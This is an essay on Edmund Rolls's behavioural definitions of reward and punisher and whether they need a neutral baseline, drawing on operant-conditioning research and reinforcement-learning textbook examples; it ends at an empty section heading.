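# Rolls's definitions of reward and punisher, and whether they need a neutral baseline

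## Reinforcement, punishment, escape and reward signals: the background

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid, and he builds a theory of emotion on these two concepts. The definitions classify stimuli by how animals respond to them, as psychologists have done since the early twentieth century. Most stimuli seem easy to classify this way, such as food as a reward and electric shock as a punisher.

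Weiss and Laties (1961) taught rats in a cold chamber to press a lever that briefly switched on a heat lamp. One can describe the rats as working to obtain warmth, which makes warmth a reward, or as working to escape the cold, which makes cold a punisher. The lever, the lamp and the presses are the same either way, so it seems that only a neutral baseline, a state that is neither rewarding nor punishing, could decide between the two descriptions. A rat that presses for more heat when it is already at a neutral temperature is obtaining something, while a rat that presses to get back up to that temperature is escaping something. But it is unclear how anyone would know which temperature is neutral without having already sorted temperatures into rewards and punishers.

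The same difficulty arises in mathematical form in computer programs that learn from numbers. Psychologists and computer scientists use some of the same words for different things.

### Learning from consequences

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a mechanism such as a button, and watched them get faster at it. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) summarized such results as the law of effect. Under this law, if an animal responds to a situation in several ways and satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one response, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after it turned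 the button, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

Because "satisfaction" sounds like a description of the cat's feelings, Thorndike defined it by observable behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs, he wrote, is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. An annoying state is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. He added that observation is the only way to determine with any certainty what satisfies an animal. Rolls's definitions clearly resemble these.

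Two features of Thorndike's account bear on the rat in the cold. First, his examples of satisfiers include both food when hungry and relief from pain, and he does not suggest that gaining something and getting rid of something are different kinds of satisfaction. Second, he assumes a middle ground that his definitions do not mark out. He writes of "indifferent" responses, but an animal also "does nothing to avoid" a state that it neither seeks nor avoids, so such a state meets half of his description of a satisfying state.

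Later psychologists stopped referring to satisfaction and counted actions instead. To show that a consequence has made an action more frequent, an experimenter must know how often the animal performed it before the action had that consequence. Psychologists call this rate the operant level. Suppose a rat presses a lever about four times an hour when pressing does nothing, and forty times an hour once pressing delivers food. The food has then strengthened pressing. The operant level is a baseline for behaviour, so an experimenter cannot tell from it whether the rat was comfortable or cold while it pressed at that rate.

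Textbooks distinguish four operations by whether the experimenter presents or removes a stimulus after an action, and whether the action then becomes more or less frequent. The textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* explains that "positive" and "negative" here mean adding and taking away, not good and bad. The last three everyday examples below come from a study guide, Pearson's *Operant Conditioning*.

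| Operation | What follows the action | Effect on the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | A stimulus appears | More frequent | A dog gets a biscuit for sitting, and sits more readily |
| Negative reinforcement | A stimulus goes away | More frequent | Aspirin ends a headache, and the sufferer reaches for aspirin next time |
| Positive punishment | A stimulus appears | Less frequent | A coach makes a late player run laps, and the player comes late less often |
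| Negative punishment | A stimulus goes away | Less frequent | Parents take away a child's video games for bad behaviour, and the behaviour declines |

These examples are easy to classify because everyone already agrees that headaches are unpleasant and video games are pleasant. Pearson's summary of the scheme relies on that agreement, since it describes the stimuli as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" as well as added and removed. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had used only adding and removing. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he called a reinforcer positive if it consists of adding something to the situation, such as food or water, and negative if it consists of removing something, such as a loud noise, a very bright light, electric shock, or extreme cold or heat. So the rat in the cold chamber counts as a case of negative reinforcement by Skinner's list, although the lever physically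 turns a lamp on.

*A Modest Proposal for a Minor Revolution in the Language of Psychology* (1993) calls the usual definitions of negative reinforcement awkward and confusing. It proposes replacing them, along with those of positive reinforcement, with definitions derived from Thorndike's. This would bring the terms somewhat closer to common sense, but it would also bring back the middle ground that Thorndike left undefined.

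### Escape and avoidance

Rolls's definition of a punisher mentions both escape and avoidance, which experimenters separate with a simple apparatus. *Punishment*, Richard Solomon's 1963 presidential address to the Eastern Psychological Association, describes an alley six feet long with a start box at one end, a goal box at the other and a floor that can be electrified. In escape training, the rat's action ends a shock that is already present. The shock comes on as the gate of the start box rises and stays on until the rat reaches the goal box. The rat quickly learns to run.

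In avoidance training, the experimenter raises the gate and waits five seconds before turning on the current. The rat usually learns to reach the goal box within that time, so a well-trained animal feels no shock, and its running now prevents the shock from starting.

Solomon also describes a second kind of avoidance, which he calls passive avoidance. He trains a hungry rat to run down the alley for food, then removes the food and electrifies both the alley and the goal box. The rat stops running and stays in the start box. Solomon calls this passive because the rat can do anything as long as it stays out of the alley. It learns what not to do, whereas the first procedure teaches it a particular response.

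Solomon draws a working definition of a punishment from these procedures. A punishment is a noxious stimulus whose ending or omission will support the learning of new escape and avoidance responses, and which the animal will reject "if given a choice between the punishment and no stimulus at all". The second condition supplies a neutral baseline. This baseline is easy to produce for electric shock, because the experimenter can switch off the current. Temperature can't be switched off, because a chamber is always at some temperature, and an experimenter can remove the cold only by making the chamber warmer.

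Even shock does not always act as a punisher. Solomon reports that its effects on rats, cats and dogs change in an orderly way as the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The strongest shocks suppress an action completely. Animals merely notice the weakest shocks, which can serve as cues or even help to strengthen behaviour. Staddon (2016), in *Reward and punishment*, mentions rats that are likely to press a lever again after receiving a weak shock for pressing it. The order of events also matters. A cat that receives a shock while eating will cry out, retreat and be slow to eat there again, and repeated shocks can lead it to starve itself. But if the shock comes first and signals that food is available, a trained cat may start eating within five seconds of it. Being a punisher therefore cannot be a property of the stimulus alone, which fits Solomon's remark that "a punishment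 is not just a punishment."

Staddon defines reward and punishment without a fixed baseline. For the learned behaviour of an individual animal, he takes them to correspond to situations better or worse than the current one. The lamp's warmth is then a reward because it improves on the current conditions in the chamber. This definition is usable, but because it only compares situations with the animal's current one, it leaves open whether the cold chamber was bad to begin with or just less good than a warm one.

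### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that drew much of its inspiration from this work on animals. It aims to build programs that learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the basic terms.

The program, or agent, interacts with an environment in a sequence of steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a number, the reward signal. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go and recharge. The designer sets the reward signal at +1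 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

The agent is not after the largest number on the next step. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all the reward signals still to come, with later ones counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). If R₁ is the next reward signal, R₂ the one after it and so on, the return is

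G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that an agent receives the reward signals −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends. (The numbers are from an exercise in the chapter.) Then

G₀ = −1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 2 = −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2.

The first reward signal is negative but the return is positive, so an agent that looks ahead may have good reason to accept the −1. The return would be −1 if γ were 0, because the agent would count only the next step, and 12 if γ were 1, because it would count every step in full.

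A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of selecting each action. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Value can differ in sign from the immediate reward signals. The chapter gives the example of an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid and receives a reward signal of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. From the middle of the bottom row, three of the four possible moves bring a reward signal of zero, but the value of that square is −1.2 (with γ at 0.9) because more bumps will follow.

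### Two uses of the word "reward"

Computer scientists usually call the number "the reward", which is easily confused with Rolls's term. Sutton and Barto note that people ordinarily use "reward" for a thing or happening that attracts an animal and that it makes an effort to get, whereas theirs is a number. They compare it to a signal inside the brain, but doubt that any animal's brain contains a single master signal of this kind.

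To find out whether a stimulus is a reward in Rolls's sense, one has to observe how an animal responds to it, whereas a designer specifies the reward signal before the agent has done anything. Sutton and Barto remark that a negative reward signal might better be called a penalty and a zero one neutral, though they generally avoid these terms for simplicity. "Neutral" is unobjectionable as a name for the number zero, but using it does not determine how the agent will behave.

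In the chapter's golf example, the designer sets the reward signal at −1 for every stroke until the ball is in the hole, so the agent never receives a positive number. The value of a position is then minus the number of strokes still needed. For a player who uses only a putter, it is −6 at the tee and −1 on the green. An agent that has learned to play well will steer the ball toward the green, although the stroke that lands it there earns −1 like any other. If Rolls's definitions apply to programs at all, reaching the green looks like something this agent works to obtain, even though the signal it receives for doing so is negative.

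Another of the chapter's examples shows how much freedom the designer has in setting rewards. An agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole from falling over. The designer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up, or −1 each time it falls and zero otherwise, with discounting. The agent seems to be earning something under the first scheme and avoiding something under the second, but under both it maximises its return by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

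The sign of a reward signal does not by itself show that anything is a reward or a punisher in Rolls's sense. The agent's selection depends on how each course of action compares with the alternatives. The chapter includes an exercise on whether the signs matter or only the intervals between the numbers. In some tasks, a designer can add the same constant to every reward signal without changing which behaviour is best.

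### Scales with and without a natural zero

Temperature is the standard illustration of how little a number's sign can mean. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, which people chose for convenience, whereas zero on the Kelvin scale is fixed by physics as the lowest possible temperature. Converting from Celsius to kelvin means adding 273.15, which preserves differences but changes ratios. 20 °C is ten degrees warmer than 10 °C, and 293.15 K is likewise ten kelvins warmer than 283.15 K. But although 20 is twice 10, the first temperature is only about 3.5 per cent higher than the second. Measurement theorists call Celsius an interval scale, because only its intervals are meaningful, and Kelvin a ratio scale.

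On an interval scale, the sign of a value is as arbitrary as the ratio of two values. A chamber at −5 °C is also at 23 °F and 268.15 K, and a rat inside it is just as cold whichever scale is used. A reward signal of −1 may likewise be negative only because of where someone put the zero.

Absolute zero is a natural zero, but it lies at the bottom of the kelvin scale, whereas a zero point that separates good from bad would have to lie somewhere in the middle. Electric charge is a closer comparison because it can be positive or negative, and a physicist can find its zero by experiment, since an uncharged body behaves differently from a positive or a negative one. The corresponding experiment for the rat would have to find a temperature that the animal itself treats as neither good nor bad, which a thermometer alone cannot identify.

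## Rolls's definitions and the case for them

Rolls wanted a definition of emotion that neuroscientists could use in the laboratory. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states that have particular functions and that rewards and punishers elicit when they arrive, end or fail to arrive. The theory's scope therefore depends on what counts as a reward or a punisher. He defines a reward as "anything for which an animal (which includes humans) will work" and a punisher as anything an animal "will escape from or avoid".

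### How the wording has changed

In his 2000 précis of *The Brain and Emotion* for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Rolls defined a punishment as anything that an animal "will work to escape or avoid". In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?* (2018), he wrote "punisher" instead and left out "work". He used the 2018 sentence again in 2025.

"Punisher" is clearer than "punishment", which can mean either the stimulus or the procedure of applying it. Leaving out "work" lets the definition cover Solomon's rat, which avoids shock by staying in the start box instead of entering the electrified alley. It would be odd to call that work. The newer wording also seems to cover more than Rolls wants, since someone whose hand jerks back from a hot pan has escaped the heat by reflex. Rolls rules this out in the next sentence of the 2025 paper, where he adds that humans and most other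 animals will perform arbitrary actions to obtain rewards and avoid punishers.

The older wording made it easier to see how close the two definitions are. The rat in the cold chamber does the same work whether we say it is obtaining warmth or escaping the cold. The newer wording uses different verbs for rewards and punishers, but the lever press still satisfies both definitions.

Rolls does not specify in either version what the animal gets if it does nothing, whereas Solomon did in his definition of a punishment. The omission hardly matters for sugar or electric shock, because any experimenter will take the absence of the stimulus as the alternative, but for temperature someone has to choose an alternative.

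### The formal definition

Rolls has also used a more formal definition since at least 1990. In *A Theory of Emotion, and its Application to Understanding the Neural Basis* (1990), he defines instrumental reinforcers as stimuli which, if their occurrence, termination or omission depends on a response, "alter the probability of the future emission of that response". He repeats this almost word for word in 2018 and 2025.

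"Alter" covers both increases and decreases. Sugar that makes a rat press a lever more often is an instrumental reinforcer, and so is a shock that makes it press less often. The definition separates stimuli that affect what an animal does from stimuli that don't, but not rewards from punishers.

In 1990 Rolls called a reinforcer a "positive reinforcer" or reward if it makes the response it depends on more probable, and a "negative reinforcer" or punishment if it makes the response less probable. ("Negative reinforcer" here means a stimulus such as shock, not the operation of negative reinforcement.) His formal definition in 2018 and 2025 omits this distinction, so it has to come from the short definitions.

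Rolls then says it "turns out to be the case" that taking a stimulus away has the opposite effect. Responses become less probable if they end a reward (time out) or if an expected reward no longer follows them (extinction). They become more probable if they end a punisher (escape) or prevent one (active avoidance). This reads like a finding, and for shock an experimenter can check it with two separate procedures. Pressing should decline if each press brings a shock, and increase if each press turns off a shock that is already on. The heat lamp does not allow two separate procedures, because the same press adds warmth and ends cold.

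The formal definition does imply one kind of neutrality. If a rat presses four times an hour when nothing follows, and just as often when each press produces a faint click, the click is not a reinforcer. This shows only that the rat does not care whether it hears the click. A comfortable rat and a freezing one might be equally indifferent to clicks, so the test does not show which of them is in a neutral state.

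Rolls qualifies the definition in two ways. A stimulus need not be reinforcing anything at the moment it produces an emotion, as long as it could be shown to have reinforcing properties. And the taste of food is a reinforcer only if the animal is hungry. Whether something is a reward therefore depends on the animal and the occasion as well as the stimulus, much as Solomon found for shock.

### Where the idea came from

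In 1990 Rolls attributed the definition of emotions as states produced by instrumental reinforcers to four earlier psychologists: J. R. Millenson (1967), Lawrence Weiskrantz (1968), Jeffrey Gray (1975 and 1981) and K. T. Strongman (1987). He also cites Millenson for the idea that a stronger reinforcer can produce a different emotion, so that pleasure gives way to elation and then ecstasy. He says that his classification of emotions differs from earlier theories, but that others had already developed the method of classifying them by reinforcing effects.

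Rolls takes from Gray an account of avoidance learning that goes back to Neal Miller and O. Hobart Mowrer. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a shock first learns to fear the tone. The fear then motivates it to learn a response that ends the tone. If a barrier later blocks that response, the rat still fears the tone, so it can try something else. If it had learned only to jump left at the sound, it would have to endure more shocks while it found a new response by trial and error, and in the wild it might not survive them. Rolls counts this flexibility among the main functions of emotion.

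On this account, avoidance is partly a kind of escape. The well-trained rat avoids the shock by escaping from the tone, which has become a punisher through learning. Rolls can therefore reasonably put "escape from or avoid" in one definition, but this leaves open whether escaping from a punisher differs from obtaining a reward.

### The case for the definitions

The best argument for defining rewards and punishers by behaviour is that anyone can check the result. In a 2014 discussion of Rolls's later book *Emotion and Decision-Making Explained* in the journal *Cortex*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed basing theories of emotion on animals' feelings. In his response to the commentators, also titled *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2015) objected that scientists and philosophers are not sure how to test for subjective feelings in many animals. It is much easier to test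 whether a monkey will work for something. He defended the operational definition as a workable approach, at least for now, and said that many scientists had accepted it on those terms.

He also pointed to evidence that emotional responses and reported feelings do not always occur together. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they have not seen a face, yet correctly identify its expression. In another experiment, neurons in the visual cortex of macaques responded for about 30 milliseconds to brief images that people do not report seeing but can identify by guessing, with accuracy much better than chance. The neurons responded for 50 milliseconds or more to images that people consciously see. Researchers who counted only reported feelings as emotion would miss some of this processing.

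I think this is a good reason not to start from feelings, but it makes a neutral baseline harder to find. A rat can't tell us that a room feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A person can, but because Rolls does not define rewards by feelings, even that report would not settle where reward begins. We have to determine that from behaviour or the brain.

A second advantage is that the definitions pick out goals and exclude automatic reactions. A dog that salivates at a bell that has accompanied food is not acting to get the food. Rolls argues that this response needs no intervening emotional state, because the brain can link the bell directly to salivation. Learning to act for food takes two stages. A monkey first associates the sight of a fruit with its taste, which makes the sight attractive, and then learns what to do to get the fruit. The second stage can involve almost any action, and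 the emotional state motivates the animal until it finds one that works.

He applies the same reasoning to habits. Suppose an animal has recently learned to press a lever for a food, and the experimenter then lets it eat that food until it is full. If the animal was pressing to get the food, it will stop. After a great deal of training, it may keep pressing because the stimulus now triggers the response whatever the food is worth. Rolls therefore restricts his definition of emotion to behaviour that the goal still controls. An observer who counted lever presses without running this test could easily mistake a habit for working to get the food.

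The third argument is evolutionary. *Emotion and decision-making explained* (Rolls, 2014), the précis that opened the discussion in *Cortex*, compares two ways in which genes could influence behaviour. They could specify a particular response to each stimulus, or they could specify which stimuli the animal should pursue or avoid. Specifying responses takes more genetic information and leaves more room for error, and the responses may become unsuitable when the environment changes. If the genes specify goals, the animal can learn how to reach them. For example, the same liking for sweetness can lead an animal to pick fruit and a person to buy it.

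Rolls estimates that there are around 100 of these unlearned or "primary" reinforcers, each specified by different genes. Other stimuli become "secondary" reinforcers when an animal associates them with primary ones. The reinforcers that genes specify only have to be useful on average. For example, animals eat saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Rolls used this example in 1990 to show that genes cannot account for everything an animal will encounter.

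This is a convincing explanation of why animals have goals, but it's less clear why the goals should come in two kinds. A rat whose genes made it rank temperatures from best to worst would learn to press the lever in the cold whether or not one of those temperatures counted as neutral. Rolls distinguishes the two kinds in the 2014 précis by saying that the brain's action systems must try to maximise the activity that rewarding events produce and minimise the activity that punishers produce. This goes beyond the definitions, which concern only what the animal does. If this is true, pursuing a reward and avoiding a punisher could be different processes in the brain even when they result in the same lever press.

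### The diagram of contingencies

Rolls uses rewards and punishers to classify emotions in a diagram with two axes that cross in the middle. A contingency here is an arrangement under which a reinforcer arrives, ends or fails to arrive. The table combines the diagram with what he wrote in 1990 about how each contingency affects the action that precedes it.

| Direction from the centre | What happens | Emotions, from mild to intense | Effect on the preceding action |
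|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A reward arrives | Pleasure, elation, ecstasy | More probable |
| Down | A punisher arrives | Apprehension, fear, terror | Less probable |
| Left | An expected reward fails to arrive, or a reward ends | Frustration, anger, rage; sadness or grief if the animal can do nothing about it | Less probable |
| Right | An expected punisher fails to arrive, or a punisher ends | Relief | More probable |

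Winning a large sum of money moves a person up the diagram, and a larger win moves them further up. Hearing a bus rapidly approaching moves them down. The death of a loved one belongs on the left because it is the loss of a reward, and it produces grief rather than anger because nothing can bring the person back. Sailing out of danger belongs on the right.

This diagram has four directions but only two possible effects on behaviour. Food for a hungry rat and the end of a shock both make the preceding action more probable, yet Rolls classifies the first under pleasure and the second under relief. To place an emotion correctly, an experimenter has to know whether the action started a reward or stopped a punisher, and the rate of pressing can't distinguish the two. Rolls also separates the loss of a reward from the arrival of a punisher, although he mentions in 1990 that people sometimes describe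 the loss of a reward as "punishing" too.

The rat in the cold chamber shows why this matters for Rolls's theory. The rat should feel something like pleasure if the lamp provides a reward, and relief if it ends a punisher. The definitions allow both descriptions, but his diagram treats pleasure and relief as different emotions and puts them on different axes. Rolls could reply that the rat feels both at once, since he accepts that one stimulus can have several reinforcing associations. That would be consistent, but it would make the diagram much less useful for telling emotions apart.

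Rolls says that intensity increases continuously away from the centre, so the centre itself must have no intensity. For example, as an experimenter dilutes a sugar solution, the pleasure it gives should fade, and plain water gives none. An animal that was not expecting sugar also has no reason to be frustrated by plain water. For sweet taste, the centre is therefore the absence of sweetness when the animal does not expect any.

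An animal that did expect sugar would find the same water frustrating, which puts this case on the left of the diagram. When a reward ends, the relevant comparison is with the moment before. So even for sugar, an experimenter cannot find the centre from the stimulus alone, and has to know what the animal expected and what it had just tasted.

Rolls said in 2025 that the diagram does not imply a dimensional theory of emotion, meaning one that places every emotion on a few common scales. The centre is therefore not the midpoint of a single scale from bad feelings to good ones. The diagram describes the emotions that one specific reinforcer might produce, and the contingencies apply to each primary reinforcer separately. Rolls says that missing out on ice cream is very different emotionally from missing out on a pleasant touch.

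There are around 100 primary reinforcers, each with its own diagram. Many of them don't need their own neutral point, because the absence of the stimulus can serve as one. These reinforcers use only part of the diagram. A sweet taste that is only ever a reward can arrive, fail to arrive or end, which uses the top and the left. Pain uses the bottom and the right. Neither stimulus has a point on a scale where it turns from good to bad.

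Temperature can change from good to bad. A change in temperature might bring a reward or a punisher, or take one away, so it could go in any of the diagram's four directions. A diagram for temperature needs a centre, which cannot be the absence of temperature. The neutral baseline is therefore a more serious problem for some of Rolls's reinforcers than for others.

An animal at the centre of one diagram is not necessarily in a neutral state overall. A starving rat that neither feels nor expects a shock is at the centre of the diagram for pain, but it is still in a bad state because it is starving.

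### What Rolls says about neutral stimuli

Rolls thinks some stimuli are neutral. In his 2015 response, he describes appraising a stimulus as decoding whether it is "a reward or a punisher or neither". In 2018, he tests his theory by asking whether stimuli that are neither rewarding nor punishing ever cause emotions, a question that makes sense only if such stimuli exist.

But he does not explain how to find a neutral baseline. He doesn't address the question where he defines his terms in 1990, 2018 and 2025, or in the 2015 response. His formal definition could be used to call a stimulus neutral if it makes no action more or less probable, but this test can fail when a stimulus is associated with both a reward and a punisher. Rolls notes that such stimuli may exist and can produce conflict or guilt. If the two associations balanced, the animal might act no more and no less often than before,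 and the stimulus would look neutral even though it wasn't.

Hunger provides a better example of neutrality. In the 2014 précis, Rolls describes how the primary taste cortex in primates identifies a taste whether or not the animal currently finds it rewarding. A monkey that is not hungry can still recognise a food and learn where to find its taste, but would not currently work for it. This shows that a stimulus can stop being a reward without becoming a punisher, though it provides a neutral point only for that food.

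Rolls comes closest to describing a baseline in a parenthetical remark from 1990. Many brain systems stay sensitive to contrast through lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress each other's activity. Rolls argues that the emotion system cannot work this way because it has to reflect "absolute levels of reinforcer" over moderately long periods. He infers that the brain must carefully control how fast the system's neurons fire when nothing is stimulating them. If this control fails, the result may be mood swings, or depression with no clear external cause.

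This suggests a possible neutral state, in which the neurons fire at their resting rate. It also conflicts with Staddon's account, which defines reward and punishment by comparison with the animal's current situation. After hours in the cold chamber, a rat with neurons of the kind Rolls describes should still register how bad the cold is, not just whether things have improved.

However, Rolls was trying to explain why moods are usually stable, not how to find the neutral point, and his explanation would be hard to use for that. To know which neurons signal reward and which signal punishment, a researcher has to record from them while presenting stimuli already known to be rewards or punishers. Removing every reinforcer would not guarantee a neutral state either, because the resting rate may drift, as Rolls says, and could then leave the animal in a low mood.

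Homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions, might provide a better baseline. Rolls wrote in 2014 that animals often work for goals set by internal signals to maintain homeostasis. Normal body temperature is an obvious candidate for the centre of the temperature diagram, since warming helps a rat that is below it and harms one above it. But his remark is about motivation in general, and he does not turn it into a rule for distinguishing rewards from the removal of punishers.

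### The criticisms of 2000

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2000 précis together with commentaries. Three of the commentaries are relevant to the definitions, and Rolls's later writings contain at least a partial answer to each.

Kupfermann (2000), in *Reward*, objected that Rolls confuses two separable concepts by tying emotion to reward and learning. Under Rolls's definition, an animal with little capacity to learn might have no emotions. Kupfermann suggested defining emotions as states that serve to optimise the performance of behaviour.

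Rolls has kept the link to learning and defended it. In 2015 he described the ability to treat stimuli as goals for arbitrary actions as an important step in evolution, because an animal with such goals needs a state that lasts until it finds an action that works. Freezing or withdrawing from a looming object needs no such state. This explains why he ties his definitions to learning, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a simple animal can be afraid without being able to learn a new way to escape. Kupfermann's alternative would not help with the baseline either, because an animal only needs some outcomes to be better than others to optimise its behaviour, and none has to be neutral.

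In *Emotion theory?*, Frijda (2000) called Rolls's theory a useful first approximation to the conditions that elicit emotions, but complained that it barely covers emotions as motivational states. He also found no rationale for what Rolls counts as a primary reward. Rolls now addresses motivation more explicitly, saying that an animal is in a motivational state while it acts to obtain an anticipated reward or avoid a punisher, and in an emotional state when the reward or punisher does or does not arrive.

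For primary rewards, Rolls answers that sweetness, for example, is rewarding because animals that worked for sweet food in the past tended to leave more offspring, and so passed on their genes. I find this a reasonable reply to Frijda if the question is why a given stimulus is a reward, but it does not provide a separate way of identifying rewards. A researcher who looked only at nutritional value would expect animals to ignore saccharin, and would learn that it is a reward only by watching them eat it.

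Killcross (2000), in *Reinforcement and punishment*, asked whether reinforcement and punishment depend on separable systems. He thought Rolls might have overlooked evidence on this, and on what makes behaviour instrumental, because Rolls relied almost entirely on experiments with non-human primates. In 2014 Rolls defended his emphasis on primates, including humans, by arguing that rodents process stimuli in simpler ways. Hunger affects the early stages of taste processing in rats, for example, whereas the primate brain identifies a taste before evaluating it. That justifies studying primates to understand human emotion, but it doesn't justify ignoring what rats might reveal about punishment.

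Rolls partly agrees with the suggestion about separate systems. In 2015 he reported that pleasant stimuli mostly activate one part of the human cingulate cortex and unpleasant ones a region just behind it. Such physiological evidence could eventually give "reward" and "punisher" a basis that does not depend on how anyone describes a lever press. But in the 2014 précis, Rolls also has all the specific reward systems operating on a common scale of value, so that an animal can choose sensibly between, say, food and warmth. Comparing values is enough for such choices, and Rolls does not say where zero on the scale would be.

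## The argument that obtaining and escaping are one relation

When an animal works, it either changes its situation or prevents a change. When the rat in the cold chamber presses the lever, it goes from a colder state to a warmer one. Any test of whether it will work for warmth therefore compares two states and can only show which one the rat prefers, and most of the problems with Rolls's definitions come from this limit.

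### Two states, then three

Suppose an animal can only be in state A or state B. It learns an action that takes it from A to B and keeps performing it, but it never performs an action that takes it from B to A, so it prefers B. Under Rolls's definitions, this same behavior shows both that B is a reward, because the animal works to obtain it, and that A is a punisher, because the animal works to escape from it.

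The argument holds whatever A and B are like. Both could be pleasant, as when a dog leaves a good dinner for a better one, or both could be painful. A rat that has to receive either a strong shock or a weak one will presumably work for the weak one, which then meets the definition of a reward. Nobody would normally call a weak shock a reward, because people have in mind a third state, in which the rat gets no shock. Solomon's definition of a punishment includes this third state.

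Adding a third state, N, does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the animal ranks N between A and B. For example, the three states might be chambers at 5, 15 and 25 °C, and the rat might prefer the warmer of any two.

| State | Does the rat work to reach it? | Does the rat work to leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| A (5 °C) | No | Yes, for N or B |
| N (15 °C) | Yes, from A | Yes, for B |
| B (25 °C) | Yes, from A or N | No |

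The middle chamber passes both tests, and adding more chambers would increase the number that pass both. If a rat ranks a hundred temperatures, the lowest-ranked passes only the test for a punisher, the highest-ranked passes only the test for a reward, and the other ninety-eight pass both.

Two ways of tightening the definitions both fail to divide the scale somewhere in the middle, where Rolls needs the division. If the animal must work for a reward from every other state, only the warmest chamber is a reward. If it need only work for a reward from some other state, every chamber except the coldest is one.

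If we call N neutral, a reward is something the rat will work to get from N, and a punisher is something it will leave for N. The warm chamber, B, is then a reward and the cold one, A, is a punisher. If we call A neutral instead, N and B are both rewards and there are no punishers. If we call B neutral, N and A are both punishers and there are no rewards. The rat makes the same choices in all three cases, so we can't tell from its choices which label is correct.

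A little arithmetic shows why. Write v(X) for the value of state X to the animal, and c for the cost of the effort. On a simple model, the animal works to get from X to Y when

v(Y) − v(X) > c.

Suppose that A, N and B have the values 1, 2 and 3. Moving up one chamber gains the rat 1, so it will press the lever if the effort costs less than that. Now subtract 2 from every value. A becomes −1, N becomes 0 and B becomes 1, so the cold chamber now looks bad and the warm one good. Moving up one chamber still gains the rat 1, and it presses exactly as before. (The same ambiguity arises for algorithms that learn from reward signals.)

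With Rolls's definitions alone, then, we can say that one thing is better or worse than another, but we need to add a neutral baseline to call either of them good or bad.

### Michael's version of the argument

The behaviour analyst Jack Michael made a similar argument in *Positive and Negative Reinforcement, A Distinction That is No Longer Necessary* (1975), where he proposed dropping the textbook distinction between positive and negative reinforcement. Lambert, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating functional differences between positive and negative reinforcement*, explain that he described reinforcement as a change of context that depends on the animal's action, without specifying whether the change adds or removes a stimulus.

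An experimenter can present a stimulus only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, so presenting it always ends its absence and removing it always ends its presence.

Skinner had considered part of this argument in 1953 and rejected it. He held that we cannot do away with negative reinforcement by saying that the absence of a loud noise reinforces, because only "absence after presence" does. He was right about the noise, but food must likewise follow its own absence, since a rat whose dish is always full has no reason to press a lever for pellets. Skinner's point therefore supports treating both cases as changes, as Michael did. In a footnote to a later paper, Michael explained that he avoided the word "reinforcer" because it suggests a static event, whereas only a change can be a consequence of behaviour.

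Under Rolls's formal definition, the effect of the heat lamp can count as the occurrence of warmth or the termination of cold. Animal trainers face the same choice of names, since a keeper who steps back from a frightened animal removes a person and provides distance. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which negative reinforcement removes something, but its subtitle calls distance a reinforcer.

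Michael's paper had little effect on textbooks. Thirty years later, Alan Baron and Mark Galizio returned to the question. According to Marr (2006), in *Through the Looking Glass*, they concluded that three decades of intensive research had given no reason to modify Michael's thesis, and that positive and negative reinforcement are equivalent. Marr welcomed the move toward coherence but said he was "of two minds" about it. Sidman (2006), in *The Distinction Between Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, was puzzled about whether Baron and Galizio wanted new terminology or something more fundamental.

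Whether obtaining and escaping are one relation matters to Rolls because he assigns different emotions to the arrival of a reward and the end of a punisher. For someone who only wants to train a dog, the question may well be one of terminology.

Lambert and colleagues looked for a behavioural difference between positive and negative reinforcement. They pointed out that both make an action more frequent by definition, so they compared sensitivity to the details of the consequence instead. Three college students solved addition problems, sometimes to turn on music they liked and sometimes to turn off a sound they disliked (the candidates included a crying baby and a fire alarm). The researchers first matched the two sounds by how much work each student would do to turn the music on or the disliked sound off.

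The students then chose between two stacks of problems. The stacks could differ in how often solving problems changed the sound (every 15 or every 45 seconds on average), how long the change lasted (30 or 10 seconds) and how soon it came (at once or after 30 seconds). Two of the students responded to these differences in the same way whether they were turning music on or turning noise off, but the third did not.

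The third student's results are only weak evidence against complete equivalence, because songs and alarms differ in many ways besides whether someone turns them on or off, and there were only three participants. The experiment also needed a neutral baseline to classify the sounds. It used silence, which, like the absence of shock, is easy to produce on demand. Lambert and colleagues counted a sound as preferred if the student chose it over silence three times in a row, and as aversive if the student chose silence three times in a row.

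### Warmth, food and safety

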